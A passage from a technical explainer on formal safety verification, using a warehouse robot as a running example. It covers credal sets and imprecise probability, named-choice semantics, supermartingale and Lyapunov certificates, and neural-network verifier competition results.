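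Results also vary widely elsewhere, and the 46.0 percent on the digits has a standard deviation of 23.2 over the five runs. The networks have only a few thousand weights and the dice test set has 68 photographs, yet verification took almost nine days of computing, against less than four for training. Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative. They also say they cannot fully explain why QLL does so well, and they have no theorem that would let a developer infer the verified share from the loss.

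### Why a truth value is not a probability of safety

A truth value of 0.83 measures how far an output is from a limit, though it resembles a probability. If the output in the worked example is a temperature, 7 °C against a limit of 5 °C has the fuzzy value 0.83, but the same temperatures in kelvin, 280.15 and 278.15, give 0.996. A probability would not depend on the temperature scale. The network also returns 7 for this input every time, so it breaks the rule with probability 1. In QLL the strength of a proof can exceed 1, which a probability cannot.

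QLL can calculate with probabilities if they are supplied. Capucci and colleagues take the probabilities of a finite set of outcomes as axioms and show that the provability of "A entails A and B" is then the probability of B given A. For one step of the robot's journey, the outcomes are a miss with a crash (0.0001), a miss that the brake corrects (0.0009) and no miss (0.999). The provability of "a miss entails a miss and a crash" is 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1, the brake's failure rate. The logic combines the probabilities correctly, but they come from the world model, not from a network's loss.

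Turning a loss into a probability requires a distribution over the inputs the system will meet. If the loss is never negative, Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that it reaches any given positive value. Suppose the average of max(y − 5, 0) over that distribution is at most 0.002. Then the output y reaches 6 with probability at most 0.002, but it may reach 5.01 with probability up to 0.2. Training minimises a different average, taken over the training images and the worst small changes to them that a search found.

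Counting the images for which a verifier proves a rule also gives a bound on how often the rule fails. If the verifier proves the rule for all of 3,000 fresh images from the robot's warehouse, then with 95 percent confidence the rule fails for at most about 0.1 percent of such images. For the QLL digit classifier, where 54 percent of images remained unverified, the same reasoning gives a bound above 54 percent, which is sound but too loose to be useful.

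That bound applies to the chance that some small change could alter the answer, which may be far higher than the chance that a random change does. For the digit classifier trained only on data, 94.0 percent of randomly altered images still satisfied the rule, although every verified image could be altered in a way that broke it. The robot's error budget needs the random-change probability for sensor noise and the worst-case probability if someone may be tampering with the signs.

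## Specifications under an uncertain world model

The robot's error budget starts from a miss rate of 0.001, but a finite set of test images can at best justify a range, say from 0.001 to 0.002. Since the brake fails with probability 0.1, the crash probability per step is between 0.0001 and 0.0002. Over 100 steps, the crash probability ranges from 0.00995 to 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0198. If the requirement has to hold for every miss rate in the range, it fails, and it would fail even if the range stopped at 0.00101.

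Assigning probabilities to the possible miss rates and averaging over them can hide a violation. Suppose the rate is either 0.0005 or 0.0015, and the engineer considers both equally likely. The crash probability then averages about 0.0099, which meets the requirement. But if the rate is in fact 0.0015, the robot will keep crashing on about 1.5 percent of its journeys. The average also depends on the equal weights, for which the engineer has no data.

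### Credal sets

Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, start from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 puzzle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on green or blue. No single distribution justifies this preference, because it would need fewer than 30 green balls and fewer than 30 blue ones, but they total 60. A set of distributions can justify it. Red has probability 1/3 in every member of the set, while green has anything from 0 to 2/3 and blue has the rest, so a bet on green or blue might be worthless.

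A credal set is a closed, convex set of distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and "closed" guarantees that a worst member exists. The term is Isaac Levi's, and Peter Walley built a general theory around it, as *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) recounts. Adding the mixtures doesn't change the worst-case probability of a single event, because a mixture never gives the event a higher probability than the higher of the probabilities its two parts give. The requirement "at most 0.01" now applies to the highest probability that any member gives to a crash. ARIA's call for proposals described credal sets as an "elegant baseline" for combining chance with nondeterminism.

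Model checkers can handle such ranges with a small change to the backward calculation that they use for policies:

```
x(k+1) = max over p in [0.0001, 0.0002] of  p + (1 − p) · x(k)
```

After 100 steps this gives 0.0198. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls a model with a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability an interval Markov decision process. The method is a case of robust dynamic programming, as described in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024). It assumes that the unknown probabilities can take their worst values separately for each state and action. This assumption makes no difference to the robot's crash probability, since a higher miss rate is always worse, but it matters a great deal for other questions.

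### Two flips of one coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. We flip it twice and ask how likely the two results are to differ.

| Assumption about the unknown bias | Probability that the flips differ |
|---|---|
| It is the same for both flips | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| It may change between the flips | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| It may change in response to the first result | 0.40 to 0.60 |

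If the coin has a fixed bias p, the two flips differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.48 when p is 0.4 or 0.6, and 0.50 when p is 0.5. If the bias is 0.4 for the first flip and 0.6 for the second, the probability is 0.4 · 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.52. In the last row, the coin favours tails after heads and heads after tails, so the flips differ with probability 0.6.

The backward calculation gives the last row, because it picks the worst bias separately for the state "first flip was heads" and the state "first flip was tails". That range is sound for an ordinary coin but far too wide. The same problem arises for a camera with a steady but unknown miss rate whenever neither the lowest nor the highest possible rate is clearly the worst, for example when calculating the probability of exactly one miss.

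### Why chance and choice do not combine

Programming languages model chance with a monad of distributions, and can model unresolved choice with a monad of sets, where each set contains the outcomes that remain possible. ARIA's *Clarification questions*, a page of answers for applicants, describes both this way. The usual way to combine two monads is a distributive law, which here would be a rule that turns a distribution over sets into a set of distributions and respects the operations of both monads. *From Multisets over Distributions to Distributions over Multisets* (Jacobs, 2021) credits Gordon Plotkin with noticing that no such rule exists. *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws* (Zwart and Marsden, 2020) sets out Plotkin's proof with four abstract outcomes, and the same proof works for concrete outcomes in a warehouse.

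Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to decide between aisles A and B, and a worker then stands in one of the two, with no known probability. Each side of the coin leaves a set of two possible outcomes. Assume a distributive law turns this into a set S of distributions over the four combinations. The law must give the same result whether we relabel the outcomes before or after applying it, and it must leave pure chance and pure choice unchanged.

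First we record only the worker's aisle. Both coin outcomes leave the set {A, B}, so the coin is irrelevant and only a pure choice remains. The worker's aisle must therefore be certain in every member of S. Next we record only whether the robot and the worker share an aisle. Both outcomes leave {same, different}, so this must also be certain in every member. The worker's aisle and whether the robot shares it determine the robot's aisle, so that is certain in every member too. But if we record only the robot's aisle, no choice remains and the result must be a fair coin. This is a contradiction, so no such law exists.

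The proof uses the facts that a set ignores repetition and order, and that a coin toss between two identical things is the same as no toss. Zwart and Marsden generalise the argument to many other pairs of monads. They also cite a stronger result by Dahlqvist and Neves, that no monad structure of any kind exists on plain sets of distributions. Multisets, which count repetitions, do have a distributive law with distributions, which Jacobs works out. They are little help here, because a world model has to leave the worker's choice open, which is different from counting the possibilities.

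Convex sets of distributions avoid the contradiction because they allow the worker's aisle to have any distribution, including that of a fair coin. They form a monad, but swapping two statements that share no variables can change the safety verdict. If the worker chooses an aisle first and the robot then tosses a coin to choose its own, they share an aisle with probability 1/2 whatever the worker chose. If the robot tosses first, the monad lets the worker's choice depend on the result, so the probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

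### Naming the choices

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) show in *Compositional imprecise probability* that the problem comes from leaving choices anonymous. If a program has the worker choose before the toss, swapping the two statements puts the toss first. The ordinary rules for "if" then let us copy the worker's choice into both branches. The copies look exactly like two separate choices, one for each aisle, so any semantics that accepts these rewrites has to treat a worker who cannot see the robot like one who can.

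Their remedy is to give each choice a name:

```
one unknown       if robot = A then worker ← knight(w)  else worker ← knight(w)
two unknowns      if robot = A then worker ← knight(w1) else worker ← knight(w2)
```

The command "knight" is short for Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty without probabilities. In the first program, the name w has two settings, and the two share an aisle with probability 0.5 under both. The second program has four settings, under which that probability is 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5.

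Formally, a computation of type A that uses a set of names g is a function from the settings of those names to distributions over A. These computations form a graded monad whose grades are the sets of names. Running one computation after another takes the union of their names, which must not overlap. Programmers can reorder independent statements again, and they can still recover the credal set by taking all mixtures of the distributions for the different settings. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that the range this monad gives for a composed program always lies within the range from the monad of convex sets. For the two flips, with one name for each, the range is 0.48 to 0.52 instead of 0.40 to 0.60.

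Programs with the same credal set can still count as different. For example, a program that returns the value of w and one that returns its opposite both give "anything from 0 to 1", but if a later statement compares the result with w, the first always agrees and the second never does. A second theorem shows that treating any more programs as equal would either confuse different credal sets or break the rules for composition.

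The first row of the coin table needs some care in the 2026 implementation, a Haskell library. The library bans repeated names on a single path because the programmer might mean either one result used twice or two flips with the same bias. Choosing once between biases 0.4 and 0.6 and then flipping twice compiles, but both biases give 0.48, so the computed answer is exactly 0.48. A coin with bias 0.5 gives 0.50. The ends of the range are enough for one flip but not for two. Choosing once among 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 gives the right answer.

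ARIA helped to fund both papers and supported Elena Di Lavore, Mario Román and Paweł Sobociński in work on *Order in Partial Markov Categories* (2025), which concerns random processes that may produce no result. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) turns a variant of the named semantics into diagrams with equational rules and adds conditioning on observations. One gap is loops, because the 2024 theory covers only finite sets of outcomes and a fixed number of choices. It applies to the 100-step journey but not to a robot that never parks.

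### Computing the range

The library compiles a program into a binary decision diagram, a graph with a node for each coin toss, two arrows out of each node, and "true" or "false" at the end of every path. Identical parts of the graph appear only once. The probability of "true" can be computed from the bottom up, since each node's value is the weighted average of the two nodes below it. The library fixes the weights for an ordinary toss and leaves them free for a named choice, which is the only change that imprecise probability requires.

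The result is linear in each free weight, so the highest and lowest probabilities occur where every weight is 0 or 1. With k weights there are 2ᵏ such settings. In one example, a robot has to advance two places in two moves, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Over the four settings, its probability of arriving ranges from 0.36 to 0.81. Computing exact bounds is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so the library also has two methods that need less computation.

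Liell-Cock and Staton timed all three methods on urns with 2 to 15 colours. The time for exact enumeration grew exponentially with the number of colours, with 8,192 settings to enumerate at 15 colours. The time for the other two grew polynomially.

The first fast method calculates with intervals, in a single pass. Its bounds are sound but can be very loose, because it does not account for the facts that the two weights of a choice add up to 1 and that a repeated name has one value. In one program, green and blue are always equally likely, so a score of 10 for green and −10 for blue must average 0, but the interval method gives a range of −5 to 5. For the warehouse robot, with a separate name for each step, the interval method's upper bound on the crash probability would roughly double at every step and pass 1 after 12 steps. The backward calculation gives 0.0198 for all 100 steps.

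The second method adjusts the free weights by gradient descent, and it stayed accurate only up to 9 colours. It reports a value that some setting of the weights reaches, so the true worst case may be worse and the method cannot prove a limit on risk. In one of the paper's examples, the printed minimum is too high. A robot crosses a road in two moves, each of which takes it forward with probability 0.5 to 0.8. It scores 10 for reaching the far side and −10 for ending in the middle. The printed minimum is 4.5, with forward probabilities of 0.8 and then 0.5. With those values the robot gets across with probability 0.4, so its score cannot exceed 4, and the definitions give −1. The true minimum is −2.5, when both moves have probability 0.5.

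### Sound abstraction

A verifier often replaces a detailed model with a coarse one with fewer states. The coarse model is a sound abstraction if it allows every behavior that the detailed one allows. An upper bound proved for the coarse model then also holds for the detailed one.

Suppose the warehouse floor may be dry or wet. The robot crashes with probability 0.0001 per step on a dry floor and 0.0002 on a wet one. Between steps, a dry floor becomes wet with probability 0.1 and a wet floor dries with probability 0.3. The coarse model has only the states "moving" and "crashed", and from "moving" the robot crashes with a probability anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The coarse model is sound because this range includes the crash probability from each detailed state. Its upper bound on the probability of a crash within 100 steps, 0.0198, is therefore valid. The true probability is about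 0.0124 from a dry start and 0.0126 from a wet one. The bound is higher because the coarse model also allows the floor to stay wet for all 100 steps.

Giving "moving" one average rate does not produce a sound abstraction, although it looks more accurate. The floor is wet a quarter of the time in the long run, so the average rate is 0.000125 per step and the probability over 100 steps is 0.0124, which is below the true value for a wet start. Even a sound abstraction preserves only statements about all behaviours, so the coarse model may have a behaviour that returns the robot to its charger when the detailed model has none.

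Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal version in a footnote. A relation links each detailed state to one or more coarse states. Any result of taking a detailed step and then passing to coarse states must also be a result of passing to coarse states first and then taking a coarse step. Read literally, the first order yields a distribution over sets and the second a set of distributions, and Plotkin's argument rules out the obvious way to compare them. The comparison works if a distribution over sets is read as the set of all distributions obtainable by choosing from each set. The footnote also gives each coarse state a single distribution, whereas the two-state example needs a range.

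Engineers can build such abstractions from measurements, but the result holds only at some confidence level. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) estimates transition ranges for each coordinate of the state separately, which greatly reduces the number of probabilities. The method assumes that the next coordinates are independent given the present state, and that limits on each coordinate's sensitivity are known. On benchmarks such as a four-dimensional robot model, the proven probability of success was up to 25 percentage points higher than with an earlier method, and memory use was up to 23 times lower.

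### Behavioural distance

An approximate model need not contain the detailed one if we can bound the difference between them. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) studies the most widely used measure of this difference. The distance between two Markov chains is the probability that their labels ever disagree when the chains run side by side and share their random draws in the way that makes disagreement least likely. If the distance is d, the value of every formula in a certain quantitative logic, including "eventually crashed", differs by at most d between the two chains. So if the probability of a crash is at most 0.008 in an approximate model at distance 0.002 from the detailed one, it is at most 0.01 in the detailed one.

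A single number for all formulas is often too coarse. Two robots that never park and crash with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.0002 per step are at distance 0.5, which Bacci and Møgelberg's rule also gave. But their probabilities of crashing within 100 steps differ by only 0.0099, and the difference is at most 0.25 for any number of steps.

The distance can also jump when transition probabilities change slightly. Suppose one robot cannot crash, and the other's crash probability per step is estimated at 0 but is really one in a billion. The distance is 0 under the estimate but 1 for any positive crash probability, because the second robot then eventually crashes. Fatmi and colleagues give an example in which a distance of 0.05 jumps to 1 under such changes, however small, and they warn against merging states based on estimated probabilities. For two states at distance 0, they prove that the distance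 stays small under small changes exactly when well-matched runs reach the same state with probability 1. Their algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a jump is possible for any given pair of states. A time limit removes this danger for the robots, because over 100 steps a one-in-a-billion risk per step adds at most one in ten million to the distance.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that must learn and act without a complete model of their environment. In Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a belief is a credal set, and the agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward. If the reward is 1 for a journey without a crash and 0 otherwise, that action has the lowest worst-case crash probability.

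A hypothesis may describe only part of the world. For example, it might be that aisle 3 is empty at least 99 percent of the time, with no claim about the other aisles. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* study how quickly an agent can learn with such hypotheses. The second paper compares the agent's reward with what the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case, which is an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight.

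According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), infra-Bayesianism also extends credal sets by giving each element of a belief an offset as well as a probabilistic part. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion, shows what the offset is for. A player draws a ball and wins a prize if it is blue. Otherwise, the player learns that it is not blue and bets the same prize on red or green. Before the draw, planning to bet on green is better because it wins with any green or blue ball, so with probability 2/3, while planning to bet on red may win with probability only 1/3. But if the player learns that the ball is not blue and updates every distribution by Bayes' rule, green has a probability from 0 to 2/3 and red from 1/3 to 1, so a cautious player abandons the plan and bets on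 red.

The infra-Bayesian update leaves the probabilities unscaled and stores the winnings from the excluded case, blue, as an offset. If green has probability g, the offset is blue's original probability, 2/3 − g. Betting on green is then worth g + 2/3 − g = 2/3, and betting on red is worth 1/3 + 2/3 − g, which can be as low as 1/3, so the player still bets on green. Liell-Cock and Staton's library rescales each setting separately when it conditions on an observation, so it would reproduce the switch to red.

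The offset depends on the prize, so the updated belief is no longer about the urn alone. This is a drawback for a safety case, because an auditor judging a world model needs claims that do not change with the agent's goals. The named choices give such claims, but each unknown in them stands for a fresh urn, and the program learns nothing about its contents from repeated draws. Interval models allow unlimited time but cannot express that two steps share one unknown rate. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can express all three rows of the coin table, because they are sets of distributions over whole histories, and an agent can learn which hypothesis is true. A robot that updates its estimate of its own miss rate on the road needs this kind of learning, and must stay within the 0.01 limit while it learns.

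## Certificates for neural networks

The robot's miss rate of 0.001 was measured on test images, but engineers can also prove some facts about a trained network directly from its weights. A type checker or a logic can then use those facts as premises. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) divides a safety proof for a program that contains a network into three lemmas. The network lemma states a property of the network as a function on lists of numbers. The scaling lemma carries that property over to physical quantities such as metres. The program lemma shows that any function with the scaled property makes the whole program safe.

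Her example is a car whose neural controller follows another car that drives at a constant speed. If the gap closes at speed v and the car can brake at rate B, the gap must be larger than v²/(2B) to avoid a collision. The network's property is that it brakes at rate B or harder whenever the gap is larger than v²/(2B). With a closing speed of 10 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the gap must be larger than 10 metres. If the car starts braking at that rate from 12 metres, the gap stops shrinking after 2 seconds, with 2 metres left.

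The scaling lemma is easy to forget. The network in the example works with numbers between −1 and 1, so the training code might divide speeds by 50. If the car's software divides by 80 instead, the network receives 0.125 for a closing speed of 10, and the car brakes as if the speed were 6.25. The car may then crash even though the network lemma is still true. Engineers who retrain the network have to prove only the network lemma again, because the other two hold for every function with the required property.

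### Bounds for a network with two units

Suppose a tiny network turns a scaled distance reading x, between −2 and 2, into a speed y, and the speed must never exceed 2.5 metres per second:

```
h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, x − 1)
y  = 2·h₁ − 3·h₂
```

The simplest method calculates a range for each unit. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2·2 − 3·0 = 4. This bound is sound but too loose, because h₁ is 2 only when x is 2, and then h₂ is 1, not 0.

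Linear bound propagation expresses the bounds in terms of x, so that errors can cancel. Between −2 and 2, h₁ never rises above the straight line (x + 2)/2. Also, h₂ is never below a·(x − 1), for any slope a between 0 and 1. Therefore

```
y  ≤  (x + 2) − 3a·(x − 1)  =  (1 − 3a)·x + 2 + 3a
```

With a = 0 the bound is 4 again, but with a = 1/3 the x term cancels and the bound is 3. Modern verifiers search for good slopes by gradient descent. No slope gives a bound below 3 in this example, so the requirement is still unproved.

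Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is not negative, so y is at most 0. If x is 0 or more, h₁ equals x, and y is at most 2x − 3a·(x − 1). With a = 2/3, this bound is 2, which is the true maximum. In both cases y is below the limit of 2.5, so the requirement holds for every reading.

One split was enough here, but a network with 30 units that might be on or off could need a billion cases. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks a linear requirement is NP-complete, so no method is fast on every network unless P equals NP. The problem is hard because a network can encode a logical formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit max(0, c − a − b) is 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" is false and 0 if it is true. A network can contain one such unit for each clause, plus units that rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. An input that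 makes every clause unit 0 satisfies the formula.

The annual competition for network verifiers includes 100 networks of this kind, for formulas with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four of the 13 tools solved all of them. Worst-case hardness is therefore of little use for predicting how hard a particular network is to verify.

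### From a verifier's answer to a premise

A verifier is a large program, and it can be wrong when it answers "the requirement holds". In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. Some of these errors were harmless, such as counterexamples written out badly, but a wrong "holds" would invalidate every proof that relies on it. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no errors in that track, although its developers had the AI model Claude write it over two months.

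A certificate removes the need to trust the tool. By Farkas's lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, someone can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. For the case where x is 0 or more, the multipliers are 2 and 1:

```
2 × ( h₂ ≥ x − 1 )
1 × ( h₂ ≥ 0 )
-------------------------------------------
3·h₂ ≥ 2x − 2,   so   y = 2x − 3·h₂ ≤ 2
```

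This contradicts y > 2.5. The certificate consists of the split at x = 0 and the multipliers for each case. A checker only has to multiply and add fractions, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers.

Komendantskaya describes how researchers built a certificate checker for the verifier Marabou. The first version was in C++ and could itself make rounding errors. A second team rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a theorem prover in which the same code can be run and proved correct.

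Her "proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code" extends the 1990s idea that a program and its proof should be delivered together in one language. She aims for a single environment that holds the program, the network and all three lemmas. When she wrote, Vehicle came closest, but it could pass network lemmas only to Marabou and program lemmas only to the proof assistant Agda. She wants connections to provers that handle differential equations and probability. Verifiers with probabilistic guarantees have no checked certificates yet, and she expects such certificates to need a proof assistant with a large library of probability theory, such as Rocq.

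Even an exact certificate applies to calculations with real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds its results. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the requirement only if a small tolerance was allowed, so in principle two tools with opposite answers could both count as right. Since 2026, only a counterexample that holds without any tolerance can show that another tool's proof is wrong.

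### Supermartingale certificates

A bound on a network's output covers one decision. To bound the risk over a whole journey, one can look for a function V that gives each state a number, roughly a measure of danger. For a risk limit of 0.01, the conditions are:

```
V(s) ≥ 0                              in every state
V(s) ≤ 1                              in every starting state
V(s) ≥ 100                            in every unsafe state
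average of V after one step ≤ V(s)    in every state that is not unsafe
```

Suppose the robot drives along the edge of a loading platform. Each step takes it one pace towards the edge with probability 1/3 and one pace away with probability 2/3. It starts 7 paces from the edge and never stops driving. Let V be 2^(7−n) when the robot is n paces from the edge, so V is 1 at the start and 128 at the edge. A pace towards the edge doubles V and a pace away halves it, so the average after one step is 1/3 · 2V + 2/3 · V/2 = V. V meets all four conditions.

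They limit the risk because, if V is frozen at its value when the robot first reaches an unsafe state, its average is still at most 1 after any number of steps. By Markov's inequality, the frozen V is then at least 100 with probability at most 0.01, so the robot has reached an unsafe state with probability at most 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, so it holds even for a robot that never parks. In the example, V reaches 128, which gives a bound of 1/128, or about 0.0078, and this is the exact probability.

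The condition that V is never negative is essential. Suppose a robot crashes on its first step with probability 1/2, and V is 1 at the start, 100 after a crash and −98 otherwise. The average value of V after the step is still 1, even though the robot crashes half the time.

A journey with a time limit fits the same pattern. For the robot that crashes with probability 0.0001 per step, V can be 100 after a crash and otherwise 0.01 times the number of steps left. This is 100 times the error credits in the corresponding Eris proof.

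*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner et al., 2022) strengthens the last condition so that the robot must also reach a target region. Outside the target, V must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at every step, unless it has already exceeded the danger level. V is never negative, so it cannot keep falling on average forever. With probability 1, either the robot reaches the target or V reaches the danger level. For a danger level of 100, the robot reaches the target without a crash with probability at least 0.99.

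Without such an addition, a lower bound on a probability is easy to get wrong. Kura, Unno and Tsukada (2026) show this in *Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points* with the random walk from the platform example. A function that is at most 1 at the edge and never falls on average need not be a lower bound on the probability of reaching the edge. The constant function 1 meets both conditions, but the true probability from one pace away is 1/2. Their rule requires a second function, R, that falls on average at every step by at least a known upper bound on the probability. Here the upper bound is 1/2ⁿ at a distance of n paces, and R = (3n + 1)/2ⁿ works, which proves that 1/2ⁿ is exact. Their prototype searches for such functions automatically but cannot yet handle exponentials, so a person would have to supply this one.

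### Training a network as the certificate

V is too hard to write by hand for a complicated robot, so Žikelić and colleagues represent it as a second neural network. Their method can train this network together with the controller or for an existing controller. The training loss measures how badly V breaks the conditions on a sample of states. For example, an unsafe state with a V of 90 is 10 below the required minimum of 100, and a starting state with a V of 1.3 is 0.3 above the maximum of 1.

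A loss of zero on the sampled states does not guarantee that the conditions hold at other states, so a verifier has to check them everywhere. Any state it finds where a condition fails is added to the training data. Training and checking repeat until the check succeeds, which may never happen.

One way to check every state is to combine a grid with sensitivity bounds computed from the network's layers. Suppose V has sensitivity 10 and a step of the robot multiplies differences between states by at most 1.2. Then the average fall in V has sensitivity at most 10 + 10 × 1.2 = 22. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, every state is within 0.005 of a grid point in each coordinate, so the average fall there differs by at most 0.11 from its value at that grid point. If V falls by at least 0.11 on average at every grid point, it never rises on average anywhere. With two coordinates from −1 to 1, this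 takes 40,000 checks. With six, it takes 64 trillion checks, which would last about two years at a million checks per second.

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three simulated control tasks with random disturbances. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports newer evidence, but only for systems without randomness, where the certificate function must behave correctly on every run instead of on average. One set of problems has 12 networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, for control tasks with two to six state variables. With time limits averaging about 90 seconds per network, the three best tools settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Another set has 80 questions about the stability of a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. The two leading tools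 answered all 80, with about 27 seconds allowed for each, and no other tool answered more than nine. Branch-and-bound does better than a uniform grid because it splits the space finely only where the bounds are tight. According to the same paper, the α,β-CROWN team reported in 2025 a further improvement that cut the running time for such stability proofs by more than half.

Neural certificates also work for hardware. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) trains tiny networks on simulated runs of a circuit design to show that the design meets a temporal specification. The network's output has to keep falling until the required event happens. An automatic solver then checks that this holds for all states, and this check takes most of the computing time. The method scaled better than traditional symbolic model checkers on the designs tested.

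### Combining certificates

If every change to the robot required a new certificate for the whole machine, the six-variable limit would rule out most real systems. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give rules for certifying the parts separately. Each part has a state, an update that depends on its input, and an output that depends only on its state. Its certificate consists of a set of safe states, an assumption about inputs and a guarantee about outputs:

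```
safe(s) and assumption(i)   implies   safe(update(s, i))
safe(s)                     implies   guarantee(output(s))
```

Suppose the two-unit network sets the robot's speed, and its guarantee is the proved limit of 2.5 metres per second. The brake's certificate assumes a speed of at most 2.5 and guarantees a stop within 1.25 metres. To combine the two certificates, the designer only has to show that the network's guarantee implies the brake's assumption, that the network's certificate covers every reading allowed for the whole robot, and that the two guarantees together imply the robot's overall guarantee. If retraining lowers the proved limit to 2.4, the brake's certificate still holds. If the limit rises to 2.7, the network's guarantee no longer implies the brake's assumption, and the designer can re-examine the brake without revisiting anything else. This is similar to the small repairs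 that ARIA, which funded both researchers, asked for when a component changes.

The rules also allow feedback, where two parts each rely on the other's guarantee. This avoids circularity because an input affects only the next state. If both parts are safe now, their present outputs meet the guarantees, so their present inputs meet the assumptions and both parts are safe at the next step.

These certificates are yes-or-no statements about states, so they don't bound the probability of failure. Supermartingales do, and they can be added. Suppose V₁ starts at 0.4 and reaches 100 if the brake fails, and V₂ starts at 0.6 and reaches 100 if the steering fails. Their sum starts at 1, never rises on average, and is at least 100 if either part fails, so the probability of any failure is at most 0.01. As with the union bound, the failures need not be independent. But V₁ must not rise on average for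 any input that the brake's assumption allows, including the worst behaviour of the steering.

For systems that move continuously, Capucci and Myers apply the rules to Lyapunov functions, which fall along every run. A part with an outside input needs a function that falls whenever it is large compared with the input. Suppose a steering error e changes at the rate −e + u, where u is a disturbance of at most 0.1. The size of e falls whenever it exceeds 0.1, so an error that starts within 0.1 stays there. Suppose e also disturbs a second part, whose error d changes at the rate −2d + e. Then d stays within 0.05 if it starts there. Capucci and Myers develop the algebra but leave the software to later work.

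### How large a network can be

ARIA wanted its languages to represent networks with around 100 million parameters. The competition's largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million. The table shows how many questions the two best tools of 2026 settled by proof or counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Questions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
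| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of photo | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of photo | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Each question about VGG-16 concerns changes to a single photograph, sometimes to only one pixel, which leave most units fixed on or off. The transformers have only two or three layers and are about 1,800 times smaller, but the verifiers failed on more than a third of the questions about them. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds approximate such products poorly. Large language models consist mostly of layers that use attention.

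A third tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but this is weak evidence because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the questions, had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples. A program that always answered "holds" would have scored about as well. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other networks.

Verifying the aircraft networks originally took between seconds and days per question, and some runs never finished. α,β-CROWN now typically needs about two seconds. The largest network was still the same in 2025, so recent progress has been in speed and in the variety of questions. Some questions remain difficult even for networks trained to be easy to verify. On six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unresolved after 1,000 seconds each, about 5 percent overall and 14 percent for the worst network.

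ARIA's aim was also more demanding than the size suggests, because it asked for a form that allows reasoning about a network's internal structure. A proof about 18 sets of small changes to photographs falls far short of that, and it doesn't show that the original answers were right.

Two sets of questions in the competition are closer to what the robot needs, because they attach a second network that generates the images. In one set, the generator draws the view ahead of a car from the distance to an obstacle and four numbers that vary the scene. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the true distance for every combination of the five inputs in a small range. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters. The two best tools settled 20 of 21 questions, and in 12 of the 20 the estimate could be too far off.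 In the other set, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft using generated images. Nine tools settled all 60 questions, 59 of them with a proof. Such a proof covers every image that the generator can draw within the given range, but no other images.

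## Obstacles in the assumptions about learned models

Every bound in the previous sections is the conclusion of an "if". The robot crashes on at most one journey in a hundred if its camera misses at most one obstacle in a thousand, if the brake fails independently of the camera, and if "obstacle" means the same in the model as in the warehouse. Each method takes something of this kind as given:

| Method | What it takes as given |
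|---|---|
| PCTL model checking | The chain's probabilities are right, and its states record everything that affects them |
| Sensitivity types | Each basic operation has its declared sensitivity |
| Graded monads and error credits | Each random step has the stated probabilities |
| Credal sets | The true distribution is in the set |
| Network verifiers | The input lies in the stated region, and the network runs as modelled |
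| Supermartingale certificates | The model gives the right distribution over next states |

Engineers can often justify such conditions for a brake from physics and long experience. This is harder for a trained network, because nobody can calculate its miss rate from its weights without a definition of which images contain obstacles.

### A miss rate from test images

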